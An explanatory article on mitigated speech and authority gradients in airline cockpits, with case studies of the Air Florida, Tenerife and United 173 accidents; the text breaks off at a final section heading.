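# Mitigated Speech and Cockpit Hierarchy in Voicing Doubtful Warnings

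## Cockpit ranks and degrees of directness

Mitigated speech uses hints, questions, hedges or politeness to make a request or warning less direct. "Would you close the window?" is a mitigated form of "Close the window." Everyone talks like this, and it is usually harmless. It matters in aviation because there have been accidents in which a junior crew member noticed a danger and mentioned it, but the captain carried on anyway. Linde, Goguen and Devenish recount in *Communication Training for Aircrews* that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, recommended assertiveness training for crews in response to a number of crashes. In the 1980s the space agency NASA, which also does aviation research, had linguists study what junior crew members had told their captains and how they had worded it.

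### Who flies, who monitors and who decides

A large airliner of the 1970s usually had three people in the cockpit. The captain was the pilot with final authority over the flight. The first officer was the junior pilot and had to monitor the captain's actions, among other duties. The flight engineer managed fuel and other systems. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) still required a flight engineer on airplanes above 80,000 pounds whose types date from before 1964, though most later designs do without one. *Group Interaction in the Cockpit*, by Krifka, Martens and Schwarz, describes the captain as experienced, with higher status and legal power, the first officer as typically less experienced, and the engineer as having fewer rights than either pilot.

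Flying the airplane and commanding it are separate jobs. Both pilots are qualified to fly, and they commonly take turns from one flight to the next. The pilot who is not flying monitors the instruments and the other pilot, and speaks up when something looks wrong. When the first officer flies, the captain monitors and remains in command. The eCFR's *Flight Operations*, the part of the US federal rules that governs airline flights, gives the captain "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft, without limitation" over the other crew members, even if the captain lacks the certificate to do their jobs. The rule dates from 1964. A more general rule, which makes the pilot in command the "final authority" on any aircraft, has changed little since the 1930s, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2018).

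This authority extends to what the crew thinks about. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) point out in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* that a captain can direct everyone's attention to a threat, whereas the others can only suggest that it deserves attention. They call a junior's proposed action a "draft order", which becomes a real order only when the captain ratifies it, out loud or by implication. A first officer who sees a danger therefore has to get the captain to notice it and then to approve doing something about it.

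Most of what anyone knows about such exchanges comes from the cockpit voice recorder. It records the crew's voices, engine noise, stall warnings and other sounds through an area microphone, which the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* places in the overhead panel between the two pilots. It also records the signals from the pilots' headset microphones and earphones, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* on the aviation reference site SKYbrary. The tapes that Goguen and colleagues used ran for thirty minutes at most, so transcripts from that period cover only the last half hour. (A US rule of early 2026 raises the requirement for new airliners from two hours to 25, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026).) The recorder does not capture gestures or glances, and a printed transcript loses most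 of the tone of voice. Transcripts label remarks from the area microphone CAM-1 for the captain, CAM-2 for the first officer, CAM-3 for the engineer and, occasionally, "CAM-?" when the speaker is uncertain.

### One request at four strengths

From eight accident transcripts Goguen and colleagues drew 1,725 separate remarks, and they rated each one for how softly the speaker had worded it. Their scale has four levels, which they illustrate with a single request:

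- Aggravated: "Listen, close that damn window right now."
- Direct: "Close the window."
- Low mitigation: "Would you close the window?"
- High mitigation: "Please, would you mind closing the window?"

The direct form counts as zero. The scale is lopsided, with two steps on the soft side and one on the harsh side, because people aggravate their requests much less often than they soften them and have fewer ways of doing it. Four levels were also the most that native speakers could reliably tell apart. (In their conclusions the researchers call it a "five-point" scale, but they defined and tested four.)

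To check that the ratings were not just a linguist's impression, the researchers gave 31 remarks from the transcripts to six airline professionals: two captains, three first officers and a flight engineer. Their agreement with the researchers was 80.1%, just above the usual standard of 80% for such a scale. The researchers attributed the disagreements to regional dialect and to the airmen's shorter training in the categories.

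Speakers can soften a remark by asking a question instead of using an imperative, by adding "would", "might" or "could" to a verb, or by ending with a tag such as "right?" or "OK?" that invites agreement. Goguen and colleagues insist that this softness is a property of the language, not of the speaker's state of mind. Someone who barks "close that damn window" may be calm, and by the same reasoning, someone who says "would you mind" may be certain that the window ought to be shut.

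### How a remark becomes a request

In all four versions of the window request, the hearer knows what the speaker wants. A speaker can also leave the request out and trust the hearer to infer it.

Speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language, explains how this works. It treats speaking as a way of doing something, such as ordering, reporting or promising, and separates what a sentence is about from what the speaker does by uttering it. "Close the window", "The window is closed" and "Is the window closed?" are all about the window being closed, but the first is an order, the second a report and the third a question.

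In an indirect request the two come apart. One of the captains in the NASA transcripts remarked, "What I need is the wind, really." Taken literally, he was reporting on his own state of mind. What he meant was: give me the wind. Goguen and colleagues explain the step from one to the other with the philosopher John Searle's account of what has to be true for a request to come off properly:

1. The hearer is able to do the thing.
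2. The sentence concerns a future act of the hearer.
3. The speaker really wants it done.
4. The utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

A speaker can make the request indirectly by bringing up only one of these conditions. The speaker can ask about the first ("Can you turn right?") or the second ("Will you be turning right?"), or state the third ("I'd like you to turn right"). The fourth concerns reasons, so the speaker can give a reason for turning without mentioning the turn ("There's a storm ahead"). The captain who needed the wind used the third condition. His crew had to see that it would be odd for him merely to report what he wanted at that moment, recall that wanting information is part of asking for it, and conclude that he was asking.

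Rank probably makes that inference easier when a captain speaks to a first officer than when a first officer speaks to a captain. On Searle's account, an order also requires the speaker to have authority over the hearer. When a captain mentions a need, everyone present knows that he could have made it an order. A first officer has no such authority over the captain, so the captain can take his remark about a need or a fact as only a remark.

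Even linguists who study a transcript at leisure have trouble telling whether an indirect remark is a request. When Krifka and colleagues sorted cockpit remarks by type, they would have classed "The door should be closed" and "Why don't you close the door?" as commands, but "It is cold in here" as a report, because nobody could be sure that the speaker wanted anything done.

### Six ways to ask for a detour

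The NASA scale measures how soft a remark is. A later scheme, by Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Judith Orasanu of NASA, sorts requests by how much the speaker spells out. For *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (1999), they asked airline pilots to read short descriptions of incidents and write down, word for word, what they would say to the pilot at the controls. In one incident, the airplane is cruising in cloud at about 31,000 feet. The weather radar shows heavy precipitation 25 miles ahead, thunderstorms hidden in the cloud have been reported, and the ride is already moderately rough. The other pilot is holding course, and the reader's goal is to keep the airplane out of that area. Captains read a version in which the first officer was flying, and first officers read one in which the captain was.

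The researchers sorted the requests into six types and ordered them from command to hint, as the table shows. A "return" is an echo on the radar screen.

| Type | Example | What the speaker leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | Nothing |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | Which of the two pilots is to act |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | Who is to act, and whether they must |
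| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | The choice of action |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | Whether this is a request or only an opinion |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | Everything except the problem |

In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer explains how these kinds of speech differ in force. A command demands compliance. A crew obligation statement is also binding, but by appeal to a duty that both pilots already have. A suggestion only proposes an action. With a hint, the speaker points to a problem or reminds the other pilot of an agreed goal, without naming an action.

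Pilots could also announce what they would do themselves. "I am going to get a clearance to deviate around these storms" is a self-directive and leaves little to discuss. "You want me to ask for clearance to deviate around this weather?" proposes the same radio call but lets the other pilot decide.

The order of the six types is not a strict ranking. A speaker using the query in the table assumes that the airplane will turn and asks only which way, so in practice the query may be more forceful than the preference below it. Hints also vary a great deal. Fischer classed "Clearance was to 9000!", addressed to a pilot at the wrong altitude, as a hint. It names no action, but only one could follow from it, and the wording is blunt. Directness about the action is separate from confidence about the facts, so a speaker can state the facts firmly without naming the remedy. Conversely, "I think we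 need to deviate" opens with a hedge but ranks second only to a command in this scheme.

### Face and the authority gradient

A pilot who wants to avoid a thunderstorm may not simply ask for a turn, partly because, as Linde and colleagues note, any utterance communicates something about the world and about the relationship between speaker and hearer. A first officer who says "Turn 30° right" is talking about the weather but also giving the captain an order.

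Politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed, describes what is at stake with the word "face", roughly the standing that a person claims in front of others. A pilot's professional face includes rank, judgment and skill, and a correction threatens all of it. Some corrections are worse than others. Fischer and Orasanu treated a small oversight as a minor threat to face, and an "altitude bust", flying through the altitude that air traffic control has assigned, as a serious one, because pointing it out challenges the other pilot's competence. The theory predicts that people become more indirect as the threat to face grows. In a cockpit that would be unfortunate, since the most embarrassing mistakes can also be the most dangerous. (The pilots' answers bore the prediction out only in part.)

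A hint protects face well. A first officer who mentions the mean-looking return questions, at most, whether the captain has seen it, and leaves the captain to decide what to do. A speaker can also protect face by asking directly and giving a reason. One pilot in the study wrote that the airplane was too far left for parallel approaches, then added "correct right immediately!" This is a direct order, but the reason given is the airplane's position, so it implies little about the speaker's opinion of the other pilot.

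How much face matters depends on who is talking to whom. The authority gradient is the difference in power and status between two people that affects whether one will challenge the other. Doctors also use the term, as when the medical site KevinMD (2013) applied it to trainees who have to speak up to their seniors. In the cockpit, the law and differences in experience both contribute to the gradient. Linde and colleagues also ask whether a captain can report a first officer for insubordination, put a note on his permanent record, or damage his prospects by speaking privately to the right person. If so, the first officer has practical reasons to be indirect, as well as reasons of politeness. Two crews with identical ranks can have quite different gradients, and a steep gradient does not prove that anyone softened what they said, which can only be shown from their words.

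### The doubtful warning

According to Fischer, indirect speech can fail in two ways. The hearer may take the remark at face value and miss the request, or may grasp the request but "mistake politeness for indecisiveness" and give it too little weight. The second failure is harder to deal with because sometimes the speaker really is unsure. English speakers ordinarily use "I think", "maybe" and "does it?" both to be polite to a superior and to express doubt. A first officer who is certain but deferential can therefore say exactly the same sentence as one who is blunt but only half convinced.

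Fischer and Orasanu's example shows how hard the two are to separate. On January 13, 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 crashed into the Potomac River in Washington. There was snow and ice on the airplane, and a frozen indicator gave the crew a false reading of engine power. While waiting to take off, the first officer had talked about icicles on another aircraft and called de-icing "a losing battle". On the takeoff roll he looked at the engine readings and said, "That don't seem right, does it?" and then, "Ah, that's not right." The captain answered that it was. The first officer said, "Naw, I don't think that's right," then seven seconds later, "Ah, maybe it is," and finally, "I don't know."

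Fischer and Orasanu suggest that the first officer may have failed because he only hinted. That fits his remarks about ice, since he never proposed going back for more de-icing. It fits the takeoff roll less well, because "That's not right" is about as direct as a report can be. The transcript of what followed is equally compatible with a junior giving way to his captain and with a man who had a few seconds to make sense of a misleading instrument and really did not know.

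Advice to "be more direct" is incomplete for a pilot in real doubt. OPSGROUP's *Fighting for Control*, written for working pilots, observes that a clear breach of procedure is far easier to challenge than a feeling that something is off, because a pilot with only a feeling may not know what to ask for. It reports that one major airline encourages its first officers to say "I am uncomfortable", which states the unease directly without making any claim about its cause. A flat command to turn back or stop would imply more certainty than such a pilot has. Hedged wording is accurate in that case, but the captain can't tell from the words alone whether the pilot is unsure or just being polite.

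## Tenerife 1977, an objection heeded and a question dismissed

Two Boeing 747s collided on a runway on the Spanish island of Tenerife on March 27, 1977. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident. The captain who caused it had heard two challenges from his crew within a minute of each other. He waited when his first officer objected that they had no clearance, but carried on with the takeoff when his flight engineer asked whether the other airplane was off the runway. The captain had the same authority both times, but the challengers differed in rank, so the case gives some indication of how much hierarchy explains.

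### Two airliners on one runway

Both flights were bound for Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria. A bomb exploded in the terminal there, the airport closed, and much of its traffic went to Los Rodeos, a regional airport on Tenerife with a single runway. Parked airliners blocked the taxiway, so departing crews had to "backtrack", taxiing down the runway and turning around at the far end.

When Las Palmas reopened, Pan Am flight 1736 was ready to leave, but KLM flight 4805 was blocking it and was about to refuel. The KLM captain took on 55,500 liters of fuel for a flight of about 25 minutes. According to *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a review of the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration, investigators believed that he wanted to avoid queuing for fuel at Las Palmas before flying home to Amsterdam.

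KLM then taxied to the end of the runway and turned around. Pan Am followed it down the runway, under instructions to take the third exit on the left. The exits had no signs, cloud was drifting across the field, and Pan Am's crew went past the third exit toward the fourth. The controller could see neither airplane and had no ground radar. The controller and both crews knew one another's positions only from the radio.

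The table gives the last 68 seconds. V1 is the speed beyond which a crew can no longer count on stopping within the runway.

| Local time | Seconds from brake release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17:05:41 | −30 | KLM's first officer objects that they have no clearance, and the captain tells him to ask for it |
| 17:05:53 | −18 | The tower begins reading out KLM's route |
| 17:06:10 | −1 | The first officer begins repeating the route back |
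| 17:06:11 | 0 | KLM's brakes come off |
| 17:06:18 | 7 | The tower answers "Okay" |
| 17:06:20 | 9 | The tower and Pan Am transmit at the same time |
| 17:06:25 | 14 | The tower asks Pan Am to report when it is off the runway |
| 17:06:30 | 19 | Pan Am agrees to do so |
| 17:06:32 | 21 | KLM's flight engineer asks whether Pan Am is clear |
| 17:06:36 | 25 | The captain answers that it is |
| 17:06:44 | 32 | The first officer calls V1 |
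| 17:06:50 | 39 | Both cockpit recorders pick up the collision |

Published transcripts disagree in two places. The FAA's version and *The Final Eight Minutes*, an annotated transcript from the American television series NOVA, both put Pan Am's agreement at 17:06:25.59, a tenth of a second after the tower started to ask, which is too soon for a reply. The table uses 17:06:29.6, the time given in other transcripts. Both also put the collision at 17:06:47.4. Fuller transcripts place the KLM captain's last exclamation at that time and the sound of impact about two seconds later.

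### The first officer's objection

The KLM crew needed both an air traffic control (ATC) clearance, which set their route once airborne, and a takeoff clearance, which allowed them to start rolling. They had neither when the captain moved the throttles forward just after lining up.

The first officer said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain replied, "No, I know that. Go ahead, ask," and held the airplane in place.

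On the directness scales, this was a strong intervention from a junior pilot. It contained an imperative, "wait", and a reason that either pilot could verify at once, so the captain had nothing to infer. Complying would delay him only a few seconds and barely embarrass him, since he could say he had known all along, whether or not he had, and turn the correction into his own order.

But the first officer had mentioned only one of the two missing permissions, the ATC clearance for the route. He then radioed that KLM was "ready for takeoff" and "waiting for our ATC clearance". The tower answered with a route that included the words "right turn after takeoff", but did not clear the airplane to take off. The captain said "Yes" as the controller was finishing, and the brakes came off three seconds after the controller stopped speaking. The captain may well have felt that he now had the clearance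 his first officer had told him to wait for, in which case he had heeded the objection as it was worded.

The first officer's next chance to object came while he was on the radio. He was a second and a half into repeating the route back to the tower when the brakes came off, and he was still transmitting when the captain said, "Let's go." He would have had to break off his call to stop the takeoff, but that explains only about seven seconds of his silence toward the captain. The recorder caught no further objection from him in the 26 seconds between the end of the call and V1.

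### "At takeoff", "Okay" and a whistle

The first officer ended his readback with "and we're now at takeoff". The transcribers were unsure of the last two words, and some listeners hear "taking off" instead. "At takeoff" is not a standard phrase, and it could mean that the airplane was in position and ready or that it was already rolling down the runway.

The controller, whom nobody had asked for a takeoff clearance, apparently took the phrase as a report of the plane's position. This was a natural reading. The Spanish investigators noted that when the Spanish, American and Dutch teams first heard the tape together, "no-one, or hardly anyone" took the phrase to mean that KLM was taking off. Language may have added to the confusion. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's video *Learning from the Tenerife Disaster* describes "a little linguistic disconnect" between a Dutch-speaking crew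 and a Spanish-speaking controller, who had to communicate in the stylized English of aviation radio.

The Spanish investigators, whom the FAA quotes, observed that the first officer added this phrase when he could have asked for takeoff clearance or pointed out that they still lacked it. He may have thought they had clearance and meant the phrase to report it.

The tower's reply began with "Okay", which was not standard either. About two seconds later the controller added, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you." In *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation called the "Okay" incorrect but irrelevant, because the takeoff had started about six and a half seconds before. That is a fair point about the decision to start the takeoff, but it is less convincing about the decision to continue, because the engines had been accelerating for only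 about four seconds and the one clear word the captain heard from the tower sounded like agreement.

Pan Am's crew did not like what they were hearing. Their captain said, "No, uh," and their first officer radioed, "And we are still taxiing down the runway, the Clipper 1736." ("Clipper" was Pan Am's call sign.) He spoke over the rest of the controller's message, which told KLM to stand by. Simultaneous transmissions on the same frequency interfere with each other, and KLM's crew heard a shrill whistle over both voices. The whistle lasted about three seconds according to Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, and 3.74 seconds according to the Aviation Safety Network, which keeps a database of accidents.

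These two messages were the plainest warnings anyone gave KLM that afternoon. One was an instruction to wait, and the other was a statement that there was an airplane on the runway. Both were direct, so politeness does not explain why they failed.

Accounts differ on how much of the two overlapping messages KLM's crew could make out. The Spanish investigators held that the whistle made the tower's message less clear than it should have been but not unintelligible. In the thread *Runway Incursion .... Tenerife 40th Anniversary* on the System Safety mailing list, one participant treats both messages as lost and suggests that their overlap was the key cause of the accident. The difference matters for assigning blame because one Spanish finding against the captain is that he "did not obey" the instruction to stand by, and he could have disobeyed it only if he had understood it.

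### The engineer's question

The next exchange did get through. The tower said, "Papa Alpha 1736 report runway clear," and Pan Am answered, "Okay, we'll report when we're clear." In the KLM cockpit, only the flight engineer reacted. "Is he not clear, then?" he asked. The captain said, "What do you say?" The engineer asked again, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes." Neither the engineer nor the first officer said any more about it, and the airplanes collided about 13 seconds later.

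The second version of the engineer's question at least named the other airplane. The captain still had to work out that the engineer was asking because he had heard Pan Am promise to call once it was off the runway, that Pan Am had not yet called, and that the takeoff therefore had to stop. In Fischer and Orasanu's scheme, the question counts as a hint. It is a weaker hint than the remark about the mean-looking return, because that speaker asserts that there is a problem, while the engineer only asked whether there was one.

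The negative form does suggest worry, since someone who asks "Is he not clear?" usually suspects that he isn't. The Dutch original ("Is hij er niet af, die Pan American?") has the same implication. But a question about a fact invites an answer, and the captain replied "Jawel", the Dutch "yes" that contradicts a negative. That answered the engineer's question, so the exchange was complete as a piece of conversation.

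By contrast, "Wait a minute" could not be answered with a fact. The captain had to comply with it or refuse.

It is hard to say whether deference softened the engineer's wording or he simply didn't know. He had good reason to be unsure, since he could not see Pan Am and had heard only a few seconds of someone else's conversation. The US Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), in its own human factors study of the accident, explained why only he noticed the exchange. In a passage quoted in the notes to the Vietnamese article *Thảm họa sân bay Tenerife*, ALPA wrote that both pilots faced "heavy demands on their attention" as visibility worsened. The engineer had finished his checks and was free to listen. ALPA also noted, and the transcript confirms, that the tower had called Pan Am "Clipper" until then and used "Papa Alpha" only this once, so the pilots may not have realized which airplane the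 message was for.

The engineer's question accurately expressed his uncertainty but didn't tell the captain what he had heard. The Pan Am crew had just said they would report when clear of the runway, and he could have repeated that without claiming to know where their plane was. The captain might still have overruled him, but he would have had to address that evidence.

The FAA blames the continued takeoff on the engineer's "lack of insistence," which is a little harsh, because he asked twice in just over two seconds and only 11 seconds separated his first question from V1. It is also unclear how much a more forceful warning would have achieved by then. V1 is calculated for an empty runway, but the Pan Am aircraft was on this one, so a crew could have started braking before V1 and still hit it, though at a lower speed.

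### The captain's standing

Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, the KLM captain, was 50 and the airline's chief flying instructor. His photograph appeared in KLM's advertising, including in the magazine aboard the airplane he was flying. After the crash, KLM at first suggested that he help with the investigation, not knowing he was the captain who had died.

The accident summary *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977* gives the crew's experience:

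| | Age | Total hours | Hours on the 747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 50 | 11,700 | 1,545 |
| First officer | 42 | 9,200 | 95 |
| Flight engineer | 48 | 17,031 | 543 |

The first officer, Klaas Meurs, had come to the 747 from the smaller DC-8. About two months before the accident, the captain, van Zanten, had conducted the check that qualified Meurs to fly it, so Meurs was correcting a superior who had recently examined him. The engineer, Willem Schreuder, had more flying hours than either pilot but the least authority in the cockpit.

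The Spanish investigators cautiously suggested that the captain's standing mattered. They wrote that after his emphatic "yes", the other two made no further objections, "perhaps influenced by his great prestige", because they could hardly imagine such an expert making so large a mistake. The FAA omits the "perhaps" in its lesson, which states that investigators believed the crew held back because of the captain's senior position. All three men had died, and the recording contains nothing about their motives.

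The recording counts partly against the theory. Meurs faced the steeper authority gradient, yet he told the captain to wait, and van Zanten did. The captain had the same prestige fifty-one seconds later, so prestige alone does not explain why Meurs didn't object again. Perhaps correcting his examiner once made it harder for Meurs to do so again within the minute, but this is a guess, and the evidence would be the same if he had simply come to believe that they were cleared.

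The Spanish wording also describes trust in an expert, which is different from fear of a superior. A junior who can't imagine that an expert is wrong has no warning to soften, because the expert's answer has removed his doubt. After "Oh, yes", Schreuder may have held back an objection, or he may have been reassured. Deference would have weakened a warning only in the first case, but both would sound the same on the tape. In either case, the captain's reputation would have kept Schreuder from pressing the question.

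### Fog, fatigue rules and haste

Several other explanations have at least as much evidence behind them as rank does.

Without the fog, somebody would have seen the other airplane. Visibility on the runway was two to three kilometers 17 minutes before the accident and 300 meters about five minutes before it. The runway's center line lights were out of service, and Pan Am's captain thought he would need 800 meters of visibility to take off without them. According to ALPA, the KLM plane had turned around in fairly clear air, but the next bank of cloud was 900 meters down the runway and drifting toward the plane, which would have given its captain a reason to take off immediately.

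Van Zanten was also running out of permitted working time. Until December 1976, a Dutch captain had wide discretion to extend his crew's duty hours. A new law, meant to keep tired crews from flying, then removed that discretion, and a captain who exceeded the limit could face fines, imprisonment or the loss of his license. Calculating the limit had become so complicated that KLM advised crews to leave it to the company. Van Zanten radioed the Amsterdam office from Tenerife, and staff there told him that there would probably be no difficulty if he left before a certain time. If there was a risk of exceeding the limit, a telex would be waiting in Las Palmas. The Spanish investigators considered this uncertainty an important psychological factor.

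The fog and the duty limits explain why the captain was in a hurry. The wording of the clearance helps explain how he could think he had permission, and the whistle helps explain why nobody corrected him. None of this explains why he carried on after a question that he did hear and answer.

It does make his answer easier to understand. The investigators described him as "a little absent" from what was said in the cockpit as takeoff approached. They thought the crew had fixed on watching the thickening fog and had less capacity left to take in what they heard. Someone in that state can still obey "wait". The engineer's hint would have been weak in any cockpit because the listener had to supply almost all of its meaning, and a captain in that state was much less likely to do so.

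### Spanish and Dutch verdicts

Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation found that the captain's actions were the "fundamental cause" of the accident. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway, and told his engineer emphatically that the Pan Am plane had left the runway. The report offered the weather, the captain's growing tension and the overlapping radio calls as possible explanations for why such an experienced pilot acted this way. It also listed "inadequate language", Pan Am's missed exit and the unusual congestion as contributing factors.

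The Spanish had investigated for 18 months, according to Time's *A chilling plane crash report*, but the Dutch authorities were reluctant to accept the result. In its published comments, the Netherlands Department of Civil Aviation acknowledged that the captain had taken off "prematurely" but attributed this to a "mutual misunderstanding" between the crew and the controller. It argued that the route clearance was ambiguous enough to be mistaken for permission to take off, and cited as evidence that Pan Am's crew had been alarmed enough to break in on the radio. It also suggested that sounds on the tape came from a football match on a radio in the tower, which might have distracted the controllers.

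The Dutch and the Spanish also weighed Pan Am's missed exit differently. The Dutch pointed out that there would have been no collision if Pan Am had turned off where it was told to. The Spanish replied, in effect, that this hardly mattered, because Pan Am twice said it was still on the runway and never reported it clear.

The Aviation Safety Network lists Spain's commission as the investigating agency, but the probable cause it quotes is much closer to the Dutch view. According to that probable cause, the KLM crew took off "in the absolute conviction that this clearance had been obtained". KLM eventually accepted responsibility and compensated the victims' families.

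The disagreement affects how to interpret "Oh, yes". On the Spanish account, a captain who had already ignored two warnings dismissed a third. On the Dutch account, he sincerely believed the runway was empty because he was sure that he had clearance. The Dutch account is more favorable to the captain, but it still implies that the engineer's question was ineffective, since a captain who was sure of a false belief would only repeat it when asked.

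### What changed on the radio

The Spanish investigators recommended that crews comply exactly with instructions and clearances, and that everyone use standard, concise and unequivocal language. They also recommended that controllers avoid the word "takeoff" in a route clearance and leave time between the route clearance and the takeoff clearance.

Aviation authorities adopted much of this. Controllers and pilots now say "takeoff" only when a controller gives or cancels permission to take off, and "departure" at all other times. A crew must repeat the key parts of an instruction instead of replying with just "OK" or "Roger". A controller who reads a route to an airplane already lined up on the runway must begin with "hold position". According to the System Safety mailing list, the accident also led to the phrase "line up and wait", which tells a crew to enter the runway but does not clear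 them to take off.

Under these rules, the first officer at Tenerife would have reported "ready for departure". The controller would have first told KLM to hold position, then described a right turn after departure. The captain would not have heard the word "takeoff" from the tower, which would have been a sign that he was not yet cleared to go.

The radio interference was harder to fix. A British engineer, Nigel Corrigan, worked on a device called Contran that prevented simultaneous transmissions, and some air traffic control units used it. The airlines opposed fitting it everywhere because of the cost, and no regulator made it compulsory.

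The new phrases apply only to radio communication. The engineer asked his question in Dutch, inside the cockpit, and airlines had no equivalent remedy for problems in how crew members spoke to each other until they began training crews to challenge their captains.

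## United 173 in 1978, remarks about fuel before the engines stopped

On December 28, 1978, a United Airlines crew had most of an hour to give a clear warning about fuel, whereas the flight engineer at Tenerife had about ten seconds to turn his question into a warning. Flight 173, a four-engine DC-8 with 189 people aboard, circled near Portland, Oregon, while the crew dealt with a landing gear problem, and kept circling until it had too little fuel to reach the runway. The crew mentioned fuel about ten times before the first engine stopped. In one of those remarks, the flight engineer contradicted the captain outright, saying "Not enough," but nobody worked out aloud how many minutes of flying were left.

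### Wheels that were already down

As the airplane descended toward Portland, the first officer, who was flying, asked for the landing gear, and the captain lowered it. The crew felt a thump, the airplane swung to the right, and only the nose wheel's green light came on. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), corroded threads had let part of the right gear's retraction mechanism pull apart. The gear fell freely into place and disabled the switch that should have indicated its position.

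At 17:12 the captain told Portland's controllers, "We got a gear problem. We'll let you know," and they steered the flight around a triangular pattern at 5,000 feet. The crew spent the next 23 minutes on checks. The flight engineer looked at the mechanical indicators on top of the wings, which showed that both main wheels were down and locked. United's manual allowed a captain to land on that evidence. At about 17:38 the captain called the airline's maintenance center in San Francisco, whose staff agreed that the crew had done everything possible. The NTSB thought he could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the malfunction, or by about 17:50.

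The captain kept the plane in the air so that the flight attendants could prepare the passengers in case the gear collapsed. When San Francisco asked whether he would land at about five past six, he called that a "good ball park" and added, "I'm not gonna hurry the girls." The manual required him to tell the lead flight attendant how much time she had. He neither gave her a time limit nor asked how long she needed, though he said afterward that he had assumed 10 or 15 minutes. The crew had not set a time to head for the airport even if the cabin wasn't ready, so the landing now depended on when the flight attendants finished.

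### What the crew said about fuel

The airplane began holding with about 13,334 pounds of fuel, enough for one hour at the about 220 pounds a minute it burned with its wheels and flaps down. The table gives the crew's remarks beside the fuel remaining, to the nearest hundred pounds. The fuel amounts come from the FAA's *Reported Fuel Time Line* (2022) or, for moments it omits, are calculated from the same burn rate.

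| Time | Remark | Captain's reply | Fuel left (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:40:47 | Captain tells United's maintenance staff that he has about 7,000 pounds | | 7,100 |
| 17:46:52 | First officer: "How much fuel we got?" Engineer: "Five thousand." | None | 5,700 |
| 17:48:54 | First officer: "What's the fuel show now, buddy?" | "Five." | 5,300 |
| 17:49:00 | Engineer mentions the fuel pump lights | "That's about right, the feed pumps are starting to blink." | 5,300 |
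| 17:50:20 | Captain asks for a card of landing weights, allowing "another fifteen minutes." First officer: "Fifteen minutes?" | "Yeah, give us three or four thousand pounds" | 5,000 |
| 17:50:34 | Engineer: "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." | "Right," apparently from a voice the transcribers could not identify | 4,900 |
| 17:50:47 | Engineer: "Okay. Take three thousand pounds, two hundred and four." | None | 4,900 |
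| 17:52:17 | Engineer begins a radio call to United's Portland office: 5,000 pounds now, 4,000 on landing | The captain had given him the landing figure | 4,500 |
| 17:56:53 | First officer: "How much fuel you got now?" Engineer: 4,000 pounds, 1,000 in each tank | None | 3,500 |
| 18:02:22 | Engineer: "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." | "Okay," then instructions for after touchdown | 2,300 |
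| 18:03:23 | Captain tells Portland "about four thousand, well, make it three thousand" | | 2,100 |
| 18:06:40 | First officer: "I think you just lost number four" | None | 1,400 |
| 18:06:46 | First officer: "We're going to lose an engine," then "We're losing an engine" | "Why?" both times | 1,400 |

(One copy of the NTSB report has 3,000 pounds for the reading at 17:56:53. Four tanks with 1,000 pounds each make 4,000, which is also the figure in Australian Aviation's *Air Safety* (1980), a reprint of the NTSB's account.)

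When the captain asked "Why?" a second time, the first officer answered, "Fuel." Each engine normally drew on its own tanks, so the number four engine could run out while the others still had fuel. The captain had just said they would land in about five minutes. At 18:07:12 he asked Portland for an approach for the first time since the trouble began.

By then the airplane was 19 nautical miles from the airport, nearly seven minutes away at its holding speed of 170 knots. By the FAA's calculation, the tanks held less than six minutes of fuel. The last engines failed at about 18:13. Two minutes later the airplane crashed in a wooded suburb six miles short of the airport, killing eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant, and seriously injuring 23 others. There was no fire, and investigators found no usable fuel.

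### Twenty-three minutes

At 17:49 the captain and both gauges and pump lights agreed on about 5,000 pounds. The rest is short arithmetic:

- 5,000 ÷ 220 = about 23 minutes of flying
- 15 × 220 = 3,300 pounds burned in the captain's fifteen minutes
- 5,000 − 3,300 = 1,700 pounds left at the end of them

The captain had asked the engineer to allow for three or four thousand pounds of fuel on landing. The plane would have had to land in less than five minutes to have 4,000 pounds left. The 1,700 pounds the captain could actually expect would last just under eight minutes.

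The engineer was right to object, but he then filled in the card with a figure from the captain's range. His "two hundred and four" was evidently the landing weight in thousands of pounds, since the loaded airplane weighed 201,927 pounds without fuel and 204,927 with 3,000 pounds of it. Soon afterward he told the Portland office that the flight had 5,000 pounds of fuel and would land with 4,000, and he confirmed a landing at about 18:05, more than eleven minutes away. The 1,000-pound difference would have lasted four and a half minutes.

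To do this sum, the crew had the quantity gauges, a clock and a dial for each engine on the pilots' panel that showed its fuel flow in pounds per hour. But the figures they read aloud made the burn look slower than it was. The engineer reported 5,000 pounds at 17:46:52, 4,000 ten minutes later and 3,000 five and a half minutes after that. At the rate those remarks implied, about 130 pounds a minute, the last 3,000 pounds would have kept them up for 23 minutes, but the crew had only about ten and a half.

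Rounding probably accounts for much of this. United had installed new fuel gauges in the airplane in May, and the total-fuel gauge moved only in steps of 1,000 pounds. The tank gauges moved in steps of 100 pounds, and the crew had to multiply the two kinds of reading by different factors. The NTSB considered whether the crew had confused them. It found signs of confusion only after engines began to fail, when the captain said a gauge had dropped from a thousand to zero. It concluded that the gauges had been accurate.

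### A direct warning about the wrong fifteen minutes

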